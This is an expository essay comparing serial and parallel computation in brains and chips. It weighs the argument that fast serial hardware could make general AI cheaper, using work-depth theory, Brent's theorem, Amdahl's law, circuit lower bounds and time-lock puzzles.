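# Serial and Parallel Computation and the Cost of Building General Intelligence

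## Serial and parallel computation in brains and chips

Serial computation carries out steps one after another, so each step can use the result of the one before. Parallel computation carries out many steps at the same time on separate units. Every real machine mixes the two, in proportions that vary widely. The human brain has tens of billions of slow neurons working in parallel, whereas an electronic processor carries out billions of steps a second in a single sequence.

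The contrast matters for the cost of building a machine with general intelligence, meaning one that can handle the broad range of mental tasks that people can. According to the cost argument, a fast serial machine needs less total computation than a slow but highly parallel brain, because the machine can do parallel work one step at a time, while many slow units cannot always divide serial work among themselves. Judging this argument requires a way to measure computation, figures for brains and chips, and a clear definition of "cheap".

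### Work, depth and width

In their textbook chapter *Parallel Algorithms*, Blelloch and Maggs describe a computation by two numbers, work and depth. *Work* is the total number of operations. *Depth* is the length of the longest chain of operations in which each must wait for the one before it. A third term, *width*, is the number of operations running at the same time.

Counting a million ballots is easy to split among many people. At one second per ballot, a single clerk needs eleven and a half days. A thousand clerks with a thousand ballots each finish in under seventeen minutes, and then have a thousand subtotals to add. They can share this task too, by adding the subtotals in pairs, then adding the results in pairs, until one number remains after ten rounds. Blelloch and Maggs draw the same scheme for sixteen numbers. Adding in pairs takes fifteen additions, the same as keeping a running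 total, but the depth, or the number of additions that must happen one after another, falls from fifteen to four. For *n* numbers, the work, or total number of additions, is *n* − 1 and the depth is log₂ *n*, so a million numbers need 999,999 additions but only about twenty rounds.

Following a trail in which each clue gives the location of the next is a deep job. With a thousand clues, the work and the depth are both a thousand steps. A thousand searchers are no faster than one, because nobody knows where to look for a clue until someone finds the one before it.

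Dividing work by depth gives the average number of operations a computation can do at once, which Blelloch and Maggs call its parallelism. It is about 50,000 for adding a million numbers and one for the trail. They also give Brent's theorem, by which a computation on *P* processors takes on the order of *W*/*P* + *D* steps, where *W* is the work and *D* the depth. Adding processors reduces only the first term. The million additions take roughly 1,000 + 20 steps with a thousand processors and roughly 100 + 20 with ten thousand. The trail has a depth of a thousand, so it takes at least a thousand steps with any number of processors.

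For machines, the matching terms are *latency*, the time between starting an operation and having its result, and *throughput*, the number of operations finished per second. If each clerk takes one second per ballot, a thousand clerks have a throughput of a thousand ballots a second, but the latency is still one second. The election depends almost entirely on throughput, while the trail depends only on latency. Machines can often hide a long latency by doing other work while they wait, as Blelloch and Maggs point out for processors that send messages across a network, but a purely deep computation has no other work to do.

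### The brain and the chip in figures

The usual figures, rounded, are these:

| | Human brain | Modern processor chip |
|---|---|---|
| Basic units | about 86 billion neurons, joined by 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses | tens to hundreds of billions of transistors |
| Pace of one unit | about 1 signal per second on average, hundreds at peak | 1 to 6 billion clock cycles per second (1 to 6 GHz) |
| Power | about 20 watts | up to hundreds of watts |

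The number of neurons in the human brain is less certain than its fame suggests. The usual figure comes from a 2009 study, and Carlsmith (2020) quotes it as 86.1 billion plus or minus 8.1 billion in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, a report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. Goriely (2024), in *Eighty-six billion and counting*, objected that the study covered the brains of only four men, which narrows the average only to between 73 and 99 billion. The one other count Goriely could find, of five elderly women, put the average between 61 and 73 billion, a range that does not overlap with the first. Lent (2025), in *Yes, the human brain has around 86 billion neurons*, defended the familiar number, stressing how hard it is to study post-mortem human brains. The dispute hardly matters here, because the highest and lowest estimates differ by a factor of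 1.6, whereas the number of synapses, the junctions where one neuron passes signals to another, is uncertain by a factor of ten.

Neurons signal mainly by spikes, brief electrical pulses of roughly constant size. Carlsmith cites recordings in which fast-spiking cells from human cortex averaged 338 spikes per second over a burst and peaked at 453. Typical rates are far lower, though harder to establish, and the main evidence for them is the brain's energy budget. AI Impacts, in *Neuron firing rates in humans*, uses that budget to estimate that the average cortical neuron fires about 0.16 times per second, and doubts that it fires much more than once. Carlsmith cites a calculation that an average of 1.8 spikes per second would use more energy than the whole brain normally consumes. Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, give a higher figure for mammalian cortex, a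 few spikes per second. Part of the gap may arise because recording electrodes tend to pick up the most active cells. One spike per second is a reasonable round estimate of the average, though it may be high.

Neurons fire slowly, but the brain has so many synapses that the total number of spikes reaching them is huge. Carlsmith estimates 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ per second, based on 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses and a firing rate of 0.1 to 1 spikes per second.

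The brain performs sequential operations much more slowly than a computer. The fastest nerve fibres carry spikes at about 100 metres per second, and a signal takes at least about a millisecond to cross a synapse. In *Why Is the Human Brain So Efficient?* (Nautilus, 2018), the neurobiologist Liqun Luo therefore estimates that the brain can perform at most about a thousand basic operations a second in sequence, compared with ten billion for a personal computer, which is ten million times as many. Clock rates also show a large gap. A processor's clock is the regular pulse that keeps its parts in step. A 3 GHz clock ticks between six and seven million times between two spikes of the fastest-firing human neurons on record, and billions of times between two spikes of an average neuron.

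The table's first row compares unlike components. A transistor is a switch with three terminals, while a mammalian neuron, by Luo's figures, takes input from about a thousand others and sends output to about as many. Both chips and brains also combine serial and parallel computation. Many of a chip's transistors switch at the same time, even when the program they run is serial. The brain also works in stages, as in Luo's example of a tennis player returning a serve of up to 160 miles per hour within a few hundred milliseconds. Signals pass in sequence from eye to brain to spinal cord to muscle, but many circuits within the retina work out the ball's position, direction and speed at once, and the motor cortex commands legs, trunk and arms together.

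Wang (2026), in *How does the brain do more with less energy?*, gives the standard estimate of 20 watts for the brain's power use. *The energy challenges of artificial superintelligence* (2023) gives 12 watts for the brain and 150 for a typical laptop processor, though 150 is high for a laptop and ordinary for a desktop. It also gives 21 million watts for Frontier, then the fastest supercomputer.

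Zheng and Meister measured human behaviour in bits, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question with both answers equally likely. A skilled typist copies about ten characters a second, and English text carries only about one bit per character because so much of it is predictable, so the typist produces about ten bits a second. Speech, blindfold Rubik's cube solving and memorising packs of cards all come within a factor of about two of that rate, while the eyes and other senses take in at least a billion bits a second. They ask why the brain needs billions of neurons to deal with ten bits a second, and they regard the question as open. A small output can take a lot of computation, as when a chess program examines millions of positions and prints a single move, so the low rate does not show that a much less parallel machine would be enough.

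### What "cheap" can mean

Computations differ in how many operations they take and how much energy, hardware, money and time they need. People often treat these measures as interchangeable, which works up to a point. Blelloch and Maggs argue that work, the total number of operations, is generally the most important measure of cost. A computer's price is roughly proportional to its number of processors, and the price of renting it is proportional to that number multiplied by the time, so a computation that takes more work costs more money. They allow that time sometimes matters more, as in weather forecasting, where the forecast has to be finished before the weather it predicts.

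Their shortcut has two weaknesses. It counts idle processors as if they were working, and it assumes that all processors cost the same. The second assumption is reasonable when comparing ten copies of a chip with a hundred, but not when comparing one very fast unit with a million slow ones, which is the comparison that matters here.

The trail of clues shows that working in parallel can greatly reduce the time a task takes while increasing the total work. Suppose somebody wants to find the end of the trail and already knows all thousand hiding places, but not their order. Following a clue or making a telephone call takes one minute. A person with a telephone stands at each place. In each round, everyone calls the place named on their note, asks which place the note there names, and replaces the name on their own note with the answer. After one round every note points two places ahead, after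 two rounds four, and after ten rounds every note names the end of the trail. Computer scientists call this method pointer jumping. It takes ten minutes instead of nearly seventeen hours, but requires ten thousand calls instead of a thousand steps.

Blelloch and Maggs describe a thriftier version. Post people at only a hundred of the places, picked at random apart from the first, and have each walk along the trail as far as the next occupied place. Only these hundred then telephone each other, for seven rounds. The longest walk will probably be about fifty steps, so the rough totals are:

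| Method | Operations | People | Minutes until the answer | Minutes of wages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One walker | 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Telephones at every place | 10,000 | 1,000 | 10 | 10,000 |
| Walkers from a hundred places | 1,700 | 100 | 57 | 5,700 |

The lone walker does best on every measure except waiting time. The hundred walkers are paid for more than three times as many operations as they perform, because most of them finish early and stand idle. Cleverer methods keep the work proportional to the length of the trail and the depth proportional to the logarithm of that length. So a job may look deep only because nobody has found a better method yet. But if nobody knows the hiding places beforehand, the extra people can't be posted at them, and the trail still takes a thousand steps, one after another.

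Energy use can diverge just as sharply from the number of operations. *Dendritic nonlinearities mitigate communication costs*, a 2026 paper on artificial neural networks, cites an estimate by Dally and colleagues that adding two 32-bit numbers takes about 20 femtojoules (a femtojoule is a millionth of a billionth of a joule), while fetching them from memory takes about 1.3 nanojoules, roughly 64,000 times as much. On those figures, a thousand additions on numbers already at hand use about 20 picojoules, while fetching one pair from memory and adding it once uses about 65 times as much.

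AI researchers mostly measure computation in FLOP, single arithmetic operations on numbers with a fractional part. This count leaves out memory and the movement of data. Carlsmith uses it throughout but calls the omission a key limitation, because a machine's arithmetic units sit idle if it cannot store the information it needs or move it fast enough. Extra operations can sometimes make up for a lack of memory, as one of Carlsmith's examples shows. The neuroscientist Eugene Izhikevich simulated a brain whose synaptic strengths would have filled 10,000 terabytes. Izhikevich did not have that much memory, so the program recomputed the brain's anatomy at every time step.

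## The argument that fast serial hardware makes intelligence cheaper

No single writer has set out the cost argument in full. The mathematician John von Neumann made about half of it in the 1950s, while comparing computers with nervous systems. Writers on AI added other parts decades later, mostly while making other points.

### Von Neumann's comparison

Von Neumann meant to present his comparison in lectures at Yale in the spring of 1956, but was too ill to give them. According to MacTutor's *Von Neumann Silliman lectures*, the unfinished manuscript came out as the book *The Computer and the Brain* in May 1958, after his death.

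Von Neumann first compared the components. A neuron took about a hundredth of a second to fire and recover. The vacuum tubes and transistors of the day took between a millionth and a ten-millionth of a second, which made them 10,000 to 100,000 times faster. But a neuron took up 100 million to a billion times less space, and its energy use was lower by about the same factor. Dividing one advantage by the other, he concluded that neurons could perform about 10,000 times as many actions per second as the artificial components in the same volume or on the same power supply. The energy comparison is long out of date. Transistors in a modern chip use a few billionths of a watt each, which is within about a factor of ten of what a neuron uses.

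From the same figures, he expected efficient brains to be highly parallel and efficient computers to be mostly serial, because small, slow parts that use little energy are better suited to doing many things at once, while large, fast parts are better suited to doing things one after another. The processors that now train AI models do not fit this prediction, since they have thousands of arithmetic units working side by side.

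Von Neumann then qualified his division, because it wrongly assumes that serial and parallel operation can freely replace each other. Some operations need the results of others, so making a serial procedure parallel may be impossible or require a different method. In the other direction, a machine that runs a parallel procedure serially needs more memory, because it must store the early results until the later steps are done.

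Von Neumann's second reason for thinking that the brain avoids long chains of steps, besides slowness, was its imprecision. Neurons signal quantities by how often they fire, and he estimated that this is accurate to two or three decimal places. In a long calculation, each step can magnify the errors of the steps before it. If every step enlarges the error by 5 per cent, 425 steps enlarge it a billionfold, and a quantity accurate to one part in a thousand becomes worthless after about 140 steps. Computers of the time carried ten or twelve decimal places to guard against this. Von Neumann inferred that the brain must use methods with less "logical depth" than ordinary mathematics, and he pointed to the retina, which reorganises the image using only three synapses in succession.

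Later readers mostly saw this as an advantage of the brain. *Von Neumann on the brain* (2015) quotes the philosophers Patricia and Paul Churchland, who wrote that a brain built like a serial digital computer would be a "computational tortoise", and that the real brain avoids this by being massively parallel and analog. Language Log's *Brain Wars* reproduces an early text, apparently by Frank Rosenblatt, on his perceptron, an ancestor of today's neural networks. The text contrasts the brain's direct, "intuitive" route to an answer with programs that can need millions of successive steps. None of these writers asked what the brain might lose by using so few successive steps.

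### Serial causal depth

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky used economics to ask how quickly an AI could improve itself. One resource it would need is time, which he described as the ability of events to happen one after another. He considered "serial causal depth" a more descriptive name. For example, nobody could invent the transistor until somebody else had discovered electricity, and extra researchers working in parallel would not have removed that wait.

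Computers can carry out far more steps in sequence than factories or brains can. Yudkowsky estimated that a 2013 processor could carry out about 10¹⁴ programmable events in sequence in a day, and about 10¹⁶ in a year. He compared this with a conversation running without a break for the past 150,000 years, with one remark every five seconds, which would contain about 10¹² remarks, a hundredth of the processor's daily total. A factory could not manage even a million steps in sequence, because the product would take too long to make and cost too much. At Luo's ceiling of a thousand basic operations a second, the brain performs fewer than 90 million in sequence in a day, roughly a millionth of Yudkowsky's figure for the processor. Yudkowsky used a stricter limit, the "hundred-step rule", of about a hundred steps for each second of thought.

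Yudkowsky counted small events, such as a single multiplication, so his count does not measure thinking. It does show that a chip can run whole families of procedures that a brain cannot. He added that computers carry out each step exactly, which removes von Neumann's other obstacle to long chains of steps. The numbers gave him a dizzying sense of how poorly people use their computers.

### The sine example and the serial coprocessor

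Jacob Cannell's *Brain Efficiency* (2022), a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that the brain is about as efficient as a conventional learning machine can be for the energy it uses. In the comments, Steven Byrnes, a physicist who works on AI safety, asked how anyone could know that no better algorithm existed. Some method of processing images might use far fewer operations than the brain's but need a thousand steps in sequence. Cannell's post allows about ten milliseconds for each step from one brain module to the next, so a brain would need ten seconds per image, and evolution would never have produced such a method, however few operations it used. A 3 GHz chip that spent ten clock cycles on each step would need about three microseconds.

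Cannell had argued earlier in the thread that biological evolution and deep learning, two very different kinds of search, have converged on similar solutions, which suggests that those solutions are good. Byrnes considered the reply that AI researchers would have found a better algorithm by now if one existed, but doubted it because the researchers took ideas from the brain and might not have invented neural networks otherwise. Byrnes also found it plausible that a thousand sequential steps are not much use for images, but was less sure that this was true of reasoning and planning.

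Cannell replied that parallel versions of algorithms tend to need only slightly more computation than serial ones, and that the physical demands of moving data outweigh the difference. Byrnes answered with the example of a program that must return sin(*x*), the sine of an angle, in two clock cycles. That leaves no time to calculate anything, so the programmer has to store the answers beforehand in a giant lookup table. With ten cycles, the program can first subtract whole turns from the angle, since the sine repeats every 2π, and then use a much smaller table. With 200 cycles, a short program can calculate the answer from scratch without a table.

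Byrnes gave no sizes, but they are easy to supply. Say that the angles run from 0 to 1,000 radians and that the answer must be right to within a millionth. The sine never changes faster than the angle does, so table entries two millionths of a radian apart are close enough. At four bytes per number, the three methods compare like this:

| Time allowed | Method | Numbers stored | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|
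| 2 cycles | look up the angle directly | 500 million | 2 gigabytes |
| 10 cycles | subtract whole turns, then look up | 3.1 million | 12.6 megabytes |
| 200 cycles | subtract whole turns, then calculate | about ten | under 100 bytes |

For the calculation in the last row, the program can use the symmetry of the sine to bring the angle into the first quarter-turn, then apply the standard series *x* − *x*³/6 + *x*⁵/120 − …. Six terms are accurate enough and take twelve multiplications and additions in total. Each operation needs the result of the one before and takes about four cycles, so the series takes around fifty cycles.

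The example has limits that matter for the rest of the argument. On a real chip, a two-gigabyte table sits in memory so far from the processor that one lookup takes a few hundred cycles, longer than the calculation it was meant to avoid. (Byrnes acknowledged that two might be the wrong number.) The table also needs fewer operations per answer than the series does, but it requires more storage and takes work to fill. Storage and computation are harder to separate in a brain, where synapses do both, so a bigger table would require more brain tissue.

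Sine is also fairly easy to compute at shallow depth. A programmer can group the terms of the series so that several are calculated at once, which cuts the depth from twelve to seven and raises the work only from twelve operations to fourteen. For sine, reducing the depth adds little work until the time limit becomes extreme, much as Cannell expected. The cost argument depends on tasks where the extra work rises early and steeply as the time limit tightens.

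Byrnes argued more broadly against assuming that intelligence requires a fixed amount of "algorithmic work" that can be measured by how much the brain does. Byrnes imagined a machine that combined a large parallel processor with a small, fast serial coprocessor, which would run the few parts of the algorithm that gain most from long chains of sequential steps. Byrnes suggested, without claiming to know, that the brain might spend memory and other resources on workarounds for those parts because it lacks such a coprocessor.

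### The argument in five premises

Together these pieces suggest an argument with five premises. The wording and order below are a reconstruction, since none of von Neumann, Yudkowsky or Byrnes put it in this form.

1. A machine can run a wide computation serially with no more work.
2. Some deep computations cannot be made shallow without far more work.
3. The brain is too slow to run deep computations in real time, so it pays for that extra work.
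4. Chips run deep computations fast and cheaply.
5. Much of general intelligence consists of tasks that have deep, cheap algorithms.

If all five hold, a machine could match the brain's abilities with less computation than the brain uses, and any estimate of the cost of AI based on the brain's activity is probably too high.

A serial machine can also run wide computations, so the work it saves on arithmetic, for example, is not offset by extra work on vision. At worst, it repeats the brain's operations one at a time, and the total work is the same. If it couldn't run them, it might save work on some tasks and waste it on others, and nobody could tell in advance whether it would do less work overall. But the same amount of work can still take impractically long. Carlsmith estimated that 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ spikes reach the brain's synapses every second. A single 3 GHz processor that handled one spike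 per clock cycle would need between an hour and four days to reproduce one second of brain activity, and it would also have to store everything in the meantime, as von Neumann warned. The practical version of the argument is therefore Byrnes's mixed machine, with parallel hardware for the wide parts.

The brain's slowness puts it at a disadvantage only if replacing serial steps with parallel units sometimes takes many more units. Liu, Preechakul and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* that some problems are "inherently serial", meaning that they can't be split efficiently into parts that run in parallel. An answer to the forum question *Are speed superintelligences feasible for modern ML* takes the opposite view, on the ground that a wide enough neural network can solve any problem. This is true if there is no limit on the width, but for some problems the width needed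 doubles with each extra bit of input.

The brain's slowness is well established, but it doesn't follow that the brain does extra parallel work to compensate. It can instead settle for a rough answer, take the steps one at a time over minutes or hours, as people do in long division, or leave the task undone. In these cases there is no extra work for a faster machine to avoid. *Biological Computing Underhang*, a forum post, claims that the number of steps the cortex can fit into a single pass determines which kinds of reasoning are possible at all, not only how fast they go. If so, a machine that can run more steps in a pass would gain useful abilities that brains lack, but reproducing the brain's existing abilities would not take less computation as a result. The machine saves computation only on tasks that the brain already does through wasteful parallel work.

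Yudkowsky's count establishes that chips are fast but leaves open whether they are cheap. Using fewer operations saves money or energy only if a serial step takes about as much of either as a parallel step does. Cannell objects on physical grounds that a serial step takes far more once the data has to travel. If Cannell is right, the machine could use fewer operations than a brain and still use more energy.

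The link to intelligence is the least certain part of the argument. Without it, the first four premises could all be true but apply only to specialised calculations. Both adjectives in "deep, cheap algorithms" are necessary. A deep algorithm that needs as many operations as the brain's saves no computation, and the brain could also run a shallow algorithm that needs few operations. "Much" has to mean a large share of the brain's operations. If only a tenth of them go on tasks with a serial shortcut, a machine that did those tasks with no computation at all would still need nine-tenths of the total.

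Opinions differ sharply on how serial intelligence is. Liu and colleagues count mathematical reasoning and sequential decision-making among the inherently serial problems. In *Hardware Hedging* (2024), the writer Gwern Branwen describes most important scientific problems as highly serial and deep learning as the exception, and suggests that AI training could also become serial one day. Evidence from scientific computing may not apply to thinking, though. The same forum answer that favors wide networks calls intelligence "an embarrassingly parallel problem", a programmers' term for one that can be split up with almost no effort. Its author thinks this is why the brain can work with such a low clock speed.

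Yudkowsky gives two of the plainest cases of machines beating brains with fewer operations, but they don't settle whether fast serial hardware makes intelligence cheaper. One is multiplying whole numbers, which people do far worse than a crude estimate of 10¹⁶ operations a second for the brain would suggest. Cannell concedes in a footnote that this is a strong case for brain circuits being inefficient. But multiplication doesn't need an especially long chain of sequential steps. A machine can compute all 400 digit products of two twenty-digit numbers at once and then add up the rows in pairs, so a brain could also multiply quickly if it had the right wiring, which people's brains lack.

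Yudkowsky's other example is chess. Garry Kasparov could hold his own against the computer Deep Blue while examining perhaps two moves a second, which Yudkowsky regards as an astonishing feat of parallel pattern recognition. Yet the later program Deep Rybka 3 played far better than Kasparov using 2.8 billion operations a second, less than a millionth of that crude estimate for the brain. The cost argument predicts this kind of reduction in computation, but Yudkowsky's own explanation is that evolution did not select Kasparov's genes for chess. A program built for chess would have that advantage whether it was serial or parallel. To support the cost argument, an example would have to show that the reduction disappears when the program is limited to few serial steps.

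### Cheaper and faster are different claims

People often argue that AI will think much faster than humans, perhaps 10,000 times faster, because chips are so much faster than neurons. The cost argument starts from the same fact, but neither argument implies the other. A machine that copied the brain's method exactly and ran it a thousand times faster, on a thousand times as much hardware, would still need as many operations per thought as the brain. A machine that had found a serial shortcut could use a tenth of the brain's operations, yet run on hardware so modest that it thought at a human pace. If human thought had no deep serial shortcuts, the cost argument would fail, but the speed claim would still hold.

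Yudkowsky's discussion of serial causal depth is about speed. He considered the objection that the first advanced AI might already be running slowly on a large share of the world's computers, and could not rule this out. He also considered the objection that fast thought might be useless without equally fast instruments and hands. He replied that most laboratories close at night so that the researchers can sleep, while telescopes and particle accelerators run around the clock, which suggests that thinking is the bottleneck in most fields.

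He nevertheless ended by writing that it "doesn't seem very probable" that returns on hardware speed would be a key continuing factor in an intelligence explosion, the runaway improvement that might follow once AI can design better AI. This reversed a view he had held sixteen years earlier. Serial speeds had barely risen since 2004, even though Intel kept building new factories, and he expected an AI to gain more from better algorithms, or from spreading onto existing machines, than from waiting for new chips. He also thought it extremely plausible that the first AIs designed by humans would use far more sequential steps per thought than necessary.

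Yudkowsky doubted that chips would keep getting faster in a way that mattered, but the cost argument relies on the speed they already have. He thought that speed was enough to bring some form of "incredibly fast thinking" eventually. His expectation that algorithms would matter most is also compatible with the argument, because a serial shortcut is an algorithm. But he never claimed that such shortcuts make up much of intelligence. His remark about surplus steps also suggests a different problem for the argument, since a machine can need a long chain of steps because its method is bad, in which case the extra steps save no work.

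## What complexity theory proves about trading depth for width

The first two premises of the cost argument are mathematical. The first, that a machine can run a wide computation serially with no more work, is a theorem. The second, that some deep computations can be made shallow only by doing far more work, has been proved for certain restricted machines but is a conjecture for computers in general.

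### Wide work on a single processor

The first premise follows from Brent's theorem, published by the mathematician Richard Brent in 1974, that *p* processors need at most *W*/*p* + *D* steps. The operations can be sorted into *D* levels so that each operation uses only results from earlier levels. A level with *w* operations takes *p* processors *w*/*p* steps, rounded up, which is less than *w*/*p* + 1. Adding this up over all *D* levels gives the bound of *W*/*p* + *D*.

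Adding sixteen numbers in pairs, for example, has levels of eight, four, two and one additions. Three processors need three, two, one and one steps for them, or seven in all, within the bound of 15/3 + 4 = 9. A single processor never has to round up. It takes fifteen steps here and exactly *W* steps in general, so running the computation serially adds no work. (The proof treats fetching data as free, which it is not on a real machine.)

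A serial machine can take a long time to run a parallel computation even if it performs no extra operations. At 10¹⁴ operations for each second of brain activity, the middle of Carlsmith's range, a unit that performs 10⁹ operations a second needs about 28 hours to simulate one second, and keeping pace with the brain takes 100,000 such units. The computation's depth adds only a millionth of a second at Luo's ceiling of a thousand sequential steps a second. At that ceiling, the brain would have to perform 10¹¹ operations at once, so it needs a million times as many units as a machine built from these faster units to perform the same number of operations.

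Many slow processors cannot always replace one fast one. The computer architect Gene Amdahl argued in 1967 that the serial part of a job limits the gain from extra processors. If a fraction *s* of the running time is strictly serial and the rest divides perfectly, *p* processors speed up the job by a factor of 1/(*s* + (1 − *s*)/*p*), a formula now known as Amdahl's law. Suppose a job takes one processor 100 hours, five of them serial. Nineteen processors finish it in ten hours and ninety-five in six, but no number of them can finish in less than five. A single processor that is ten times faster also takes ten hours, and one that is fifty times faster takes two. Using ninety-five processors is also wasteful, since they take 570 processor-hours to do 100 hours of work.

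Amdahl's law sets a hard limit on parallel speedup only for a fixed job and a fixed method, though Liu and colleagues cite it as a hard upper limit on what parallelism can achieve. John Gustafson pointed out in 1988 that people with more processors usually take on bigger jobs. If the parallel part grows to 9,500 hours while the serial part stays at five hours, ninety-five processors speed up the job ninetyfold. Someone may also find a parallel method for the five hours of work that looked serial.

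### What it costs to save steps

Brent's theorem shows that a serial machine never has to do more work than a parallel one. It may do much less, because it can use each result to decide what to do next. For example, it can find a name's place in an alphabetical list of about a million names with twenty comparisons. Each comparison checks the name in the middle of the remaining list and rules out half of that list.

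Making several comparisons at once can speed up the search of a sorted list. A round of *k* evenly spaced comparisons splits the list into *k* + 1 parts, and the next round has to search only one of them.

| Rounds | Comparisons in each round | Comparisons in total |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1 | 20 |
| 10 | 3 | 30 |
| 5 | 15 | 75 |
| 2 | 1,023 | 2,046 |
| 1 | 1,048,575 | 1,048,575 |

No other spacing of the *k* comparisons guarantees a better result, because at least one part will always contain at least an equal share of the remaining names, and the wanted name may be in it. For searches by comparison, then, the second premise is a theorem. But halving the number of rounds requires only 50% more comparisons, and a brain with time for five rounds would make fewer than four times the minimum. The extra work becomes extreme only when there is time for one or two rounds, much as with Byrnes's sine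 table.

The number of units needed to reduce depth also depends on what each unit can do. The standard example is parity, which is whether a string of bits contains an odd number of ones. An exclusive-or (XOR) gate takes two bits and outputs 1 if they differ. A chain of 31 XOR gates computes the parity of 32 bits in 31 steps. A tree that combines the bits in pairs also uses 31 gates, but arranges them in levels of 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1, so it takes only five steps.

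With only two levels, and only AND, OR and NOT gates, the circuit needs about 2 billion gates. In one such design, each AND gate recognises some of the odd strings, and one OR gate combines the results. An AND gate that left out any of the 32 bits would accept even strings as well as odd ones, because flipping the missing bit changes the parity but not the gate's output. Each AND gate can therefore recognise only one string, and half of the 2³² possible strings are odd, so the circuit needs 2³¹ AND gates. Allowing a third level reduces the total to 257 gates, because the circuit can then treat the string as eight groups of four bits.

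| Circuit for the parity of 32 bits | Levels | Gates | Connections into gates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of XOR gates | 31 | 31 | 62 |
| Tree of XOR gates | 5 | 31 | 62 |
| AND and OR gates | 3 | 257 | 8,832 |
| AND and OR gates | 2 | 2.1 billion | 71 billion |
| Threshold gates | 2 | 33 | 1,056 |

Adding a few levels does not remove the problem for longer strings. In the 1980s, several researchers proved that for AND, OR and NOT circuits with any fixed number of levels, the number of gates needed grows faster than any fixed power of the string's length.

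The table's last row uses threshold gates, each of which outputs 1 if at least a set number of its inputs are 1. Thirty-two of them can test whether the string has at least one 1, at least two, and so on up to thirty-two. If the string has five 1s, only the first five gates output 1. A final gate takes the number of odd-numbered gates that output 1 and subtracts the number of even-numbered gates that do, which gives 3 − 2 = 1 for five 1s and 3 − 3 = 0 for six.

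TC⁰ is the class of problems that threshold circuits can solve with a fixed number of levels and a number of gates that grows no faster than some fixed power of the input length. It includes multiplying whole numbers and anything that a transformer, the kind of network behind today's language models, can compute in a single pass. A threshold gate is also a crude model of a neuron, which fires when its combined input is strong enough. The two billion gates are therefore a poor guide to how many neurons a brain would need to compute parity.

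Matus Telgarsky proved in 2016 that some functions need exponentially more units in a shallow neural network than in a deep one. His example is a zigzag line made by repeated folding. If each unit outputs zero up to some threshold and then rises in a straight line, two units can fold the range from 0 to 1 in half, and each further pair doubles the number of peaks. Forty units, arranged as twenty pairs in sequence, produce a line with about a million straight segments. In a network with a single layer, each unit can add only one bend, so the same line takes about a million units. A processor with ordinary arithmetic can compute the line without either network by multiplying the input by 2¹⁹, dropping the whole-number part and folding once.

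### Chains that shorten and chains that do not

Many long chains of steps have a shallow equivalent that nobody would guess from looking at them. Consider a savings account in which each month's balance is the previous balance multiplied by some number *a*, plus a deposit *b*, with different values every month. Working out the balance after 1,000 months takes 2,000 operations, each of which seems to need the one before. But two months in a row have the same effect as a single month with different values, since

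*a*₂(*a*₁*x* + *b*₁) + *b*₂ = (*a*₁*a*₂)*x* + (*a*₂*b*₁ + *b*₂).

Many processors can therefore merge the months in pairs without knowing the balance *x*, then keep merging the results in pairs until a single rule covers all 1,000 months after ten rounds. This raises the work from 2,000 operations to about 3,000 and reduces the depth from 2,000 to 22.

Brent's 1974 paper proved more generally that a machine with *p* processors can evaluate any arithmetic expression containing *n* numbers in 4 log₂ *n* + 10(*n* − 1)/*p* steps, however deeply its brackets are nested. For a million numbers and a million processors, this is about 90 steps instead of a million, and the total work increases by at most roughly ten times.

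The method breaks down when a computation keeps reusing its intermediate results. Squaring a number uses it twice, so writing thirty successive squarings as one expression takes about a billion copies of the starting number. Repeated squaring is the best-known candidate for a chain of steps that nobody can shorten. Each of its *t* steps squares the current number and keeps the remainder after dividing by a large number *N*.

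A small example shows where a shortcut could come from. With *N* = 77 and a starting value of 2, the results are 4, 16, 25, 9, then 4 again. After 1,000 squarings, the result is the remainder of 2 raised to the power 2¹⁰⁰⁰ after division by 77. Since 77 is 7 × 11, Euler's theorem implies that the remainders of the powers of 2 repeat every (7 − 1) × (11 − 1) = 60 places. Dividing 2¹⁰⁰⁰ by 60 leaves a remainder of 16, so the answer is the remainder of 2¹⁶ after division by 77, which is 9. The whole calculation takes fewer than twenty multiplications, but it depends on knowing that 77 is 7 × 11. If *N* is the product of two secret prime numbers with hundreds of digits each, nobody knows how to use this shortcut without first finding those primes.

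In 1996 the cryptographers Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and David Wagner used this gap to design time-lock puzzles, which hide a message until someone has done a long serial computation. The setter knows the prime factors and needs only a few thousand multiplications. Everyone else has to go through the chain. Rivest published such a puzzle in 1999, with a 616-digit *N* and about 80 trillion squarings, and expected it to last 35 years. The programmer Bernard Fabrot solved it in 2019 after about three and a half years on an ordinary processor. Fabrot got there early by running the chain quickly, not by dividing it up. (A single squaring of a 616-digit number does contain plenty of parallel work, which special hardware can exploit.)

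Factoring *N* is a known way to replace the chain with parallel work, since many machines can share the search for the factors. By the usual estimate, factoring a number of this size takes about 2¹¹², or 5 × 10³³, operations, while the chain takes around 10¹⁷. The parallel method would therefore need more than 10¹⁶ times as much work.

That figure assumes that factoring is as hard as the public record suggests. On 2 December 2026, the US National Security Agency (NSA) and two other government offices disclosed in a joint statement that AI companies had made discoveries that affect some of the cryptography now in use but pose no immediate and widespread threat to it. Johnson (2026) reported in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’* that neither the companies nor the government have identified the affected systems, and that talk of broken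 RSA encryption, which also relies on the difficulty of factoring, is speculation. Repeated squaring still has no publicly known shortcut.

A shallow method can require exponentially more work, or otherwise more than is feasible, but a method with logarithmic depth often avoids nearly all of this extra work. Addition, parity and the savings account example can all be computed in far less depth with little or no extra work. The asymmetry between serial and parallel computation matters for problems like repeated squaring, but not every long chain of steps is such a problem.

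### P, NC and an unproved conjecture

Complexity theorists use two classes to study which problems are hard to parallelize. The class P consists of the yes-or-no problems that a serial machine can solve in polynomial time, meaning the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the input length *n*. The class NC consists of those that a machine with polynomially many processors can solve in time polynomial in log *n*, as the complexity theorist Scott Aaronson explained in *Bipartite matching is in NC!* (2026). For an input of a million bits, (log₂ *n*)² is only about 400 steps. Every problem in NC is also in P, because by Brent's theorem one processor can do all the work in polynomial time. Most researchers believe that some problems in P are outside NC. Liu and colleagues base their definition of "inherently serial" on this belief, using an equivalent class defined by threshold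 circuits.

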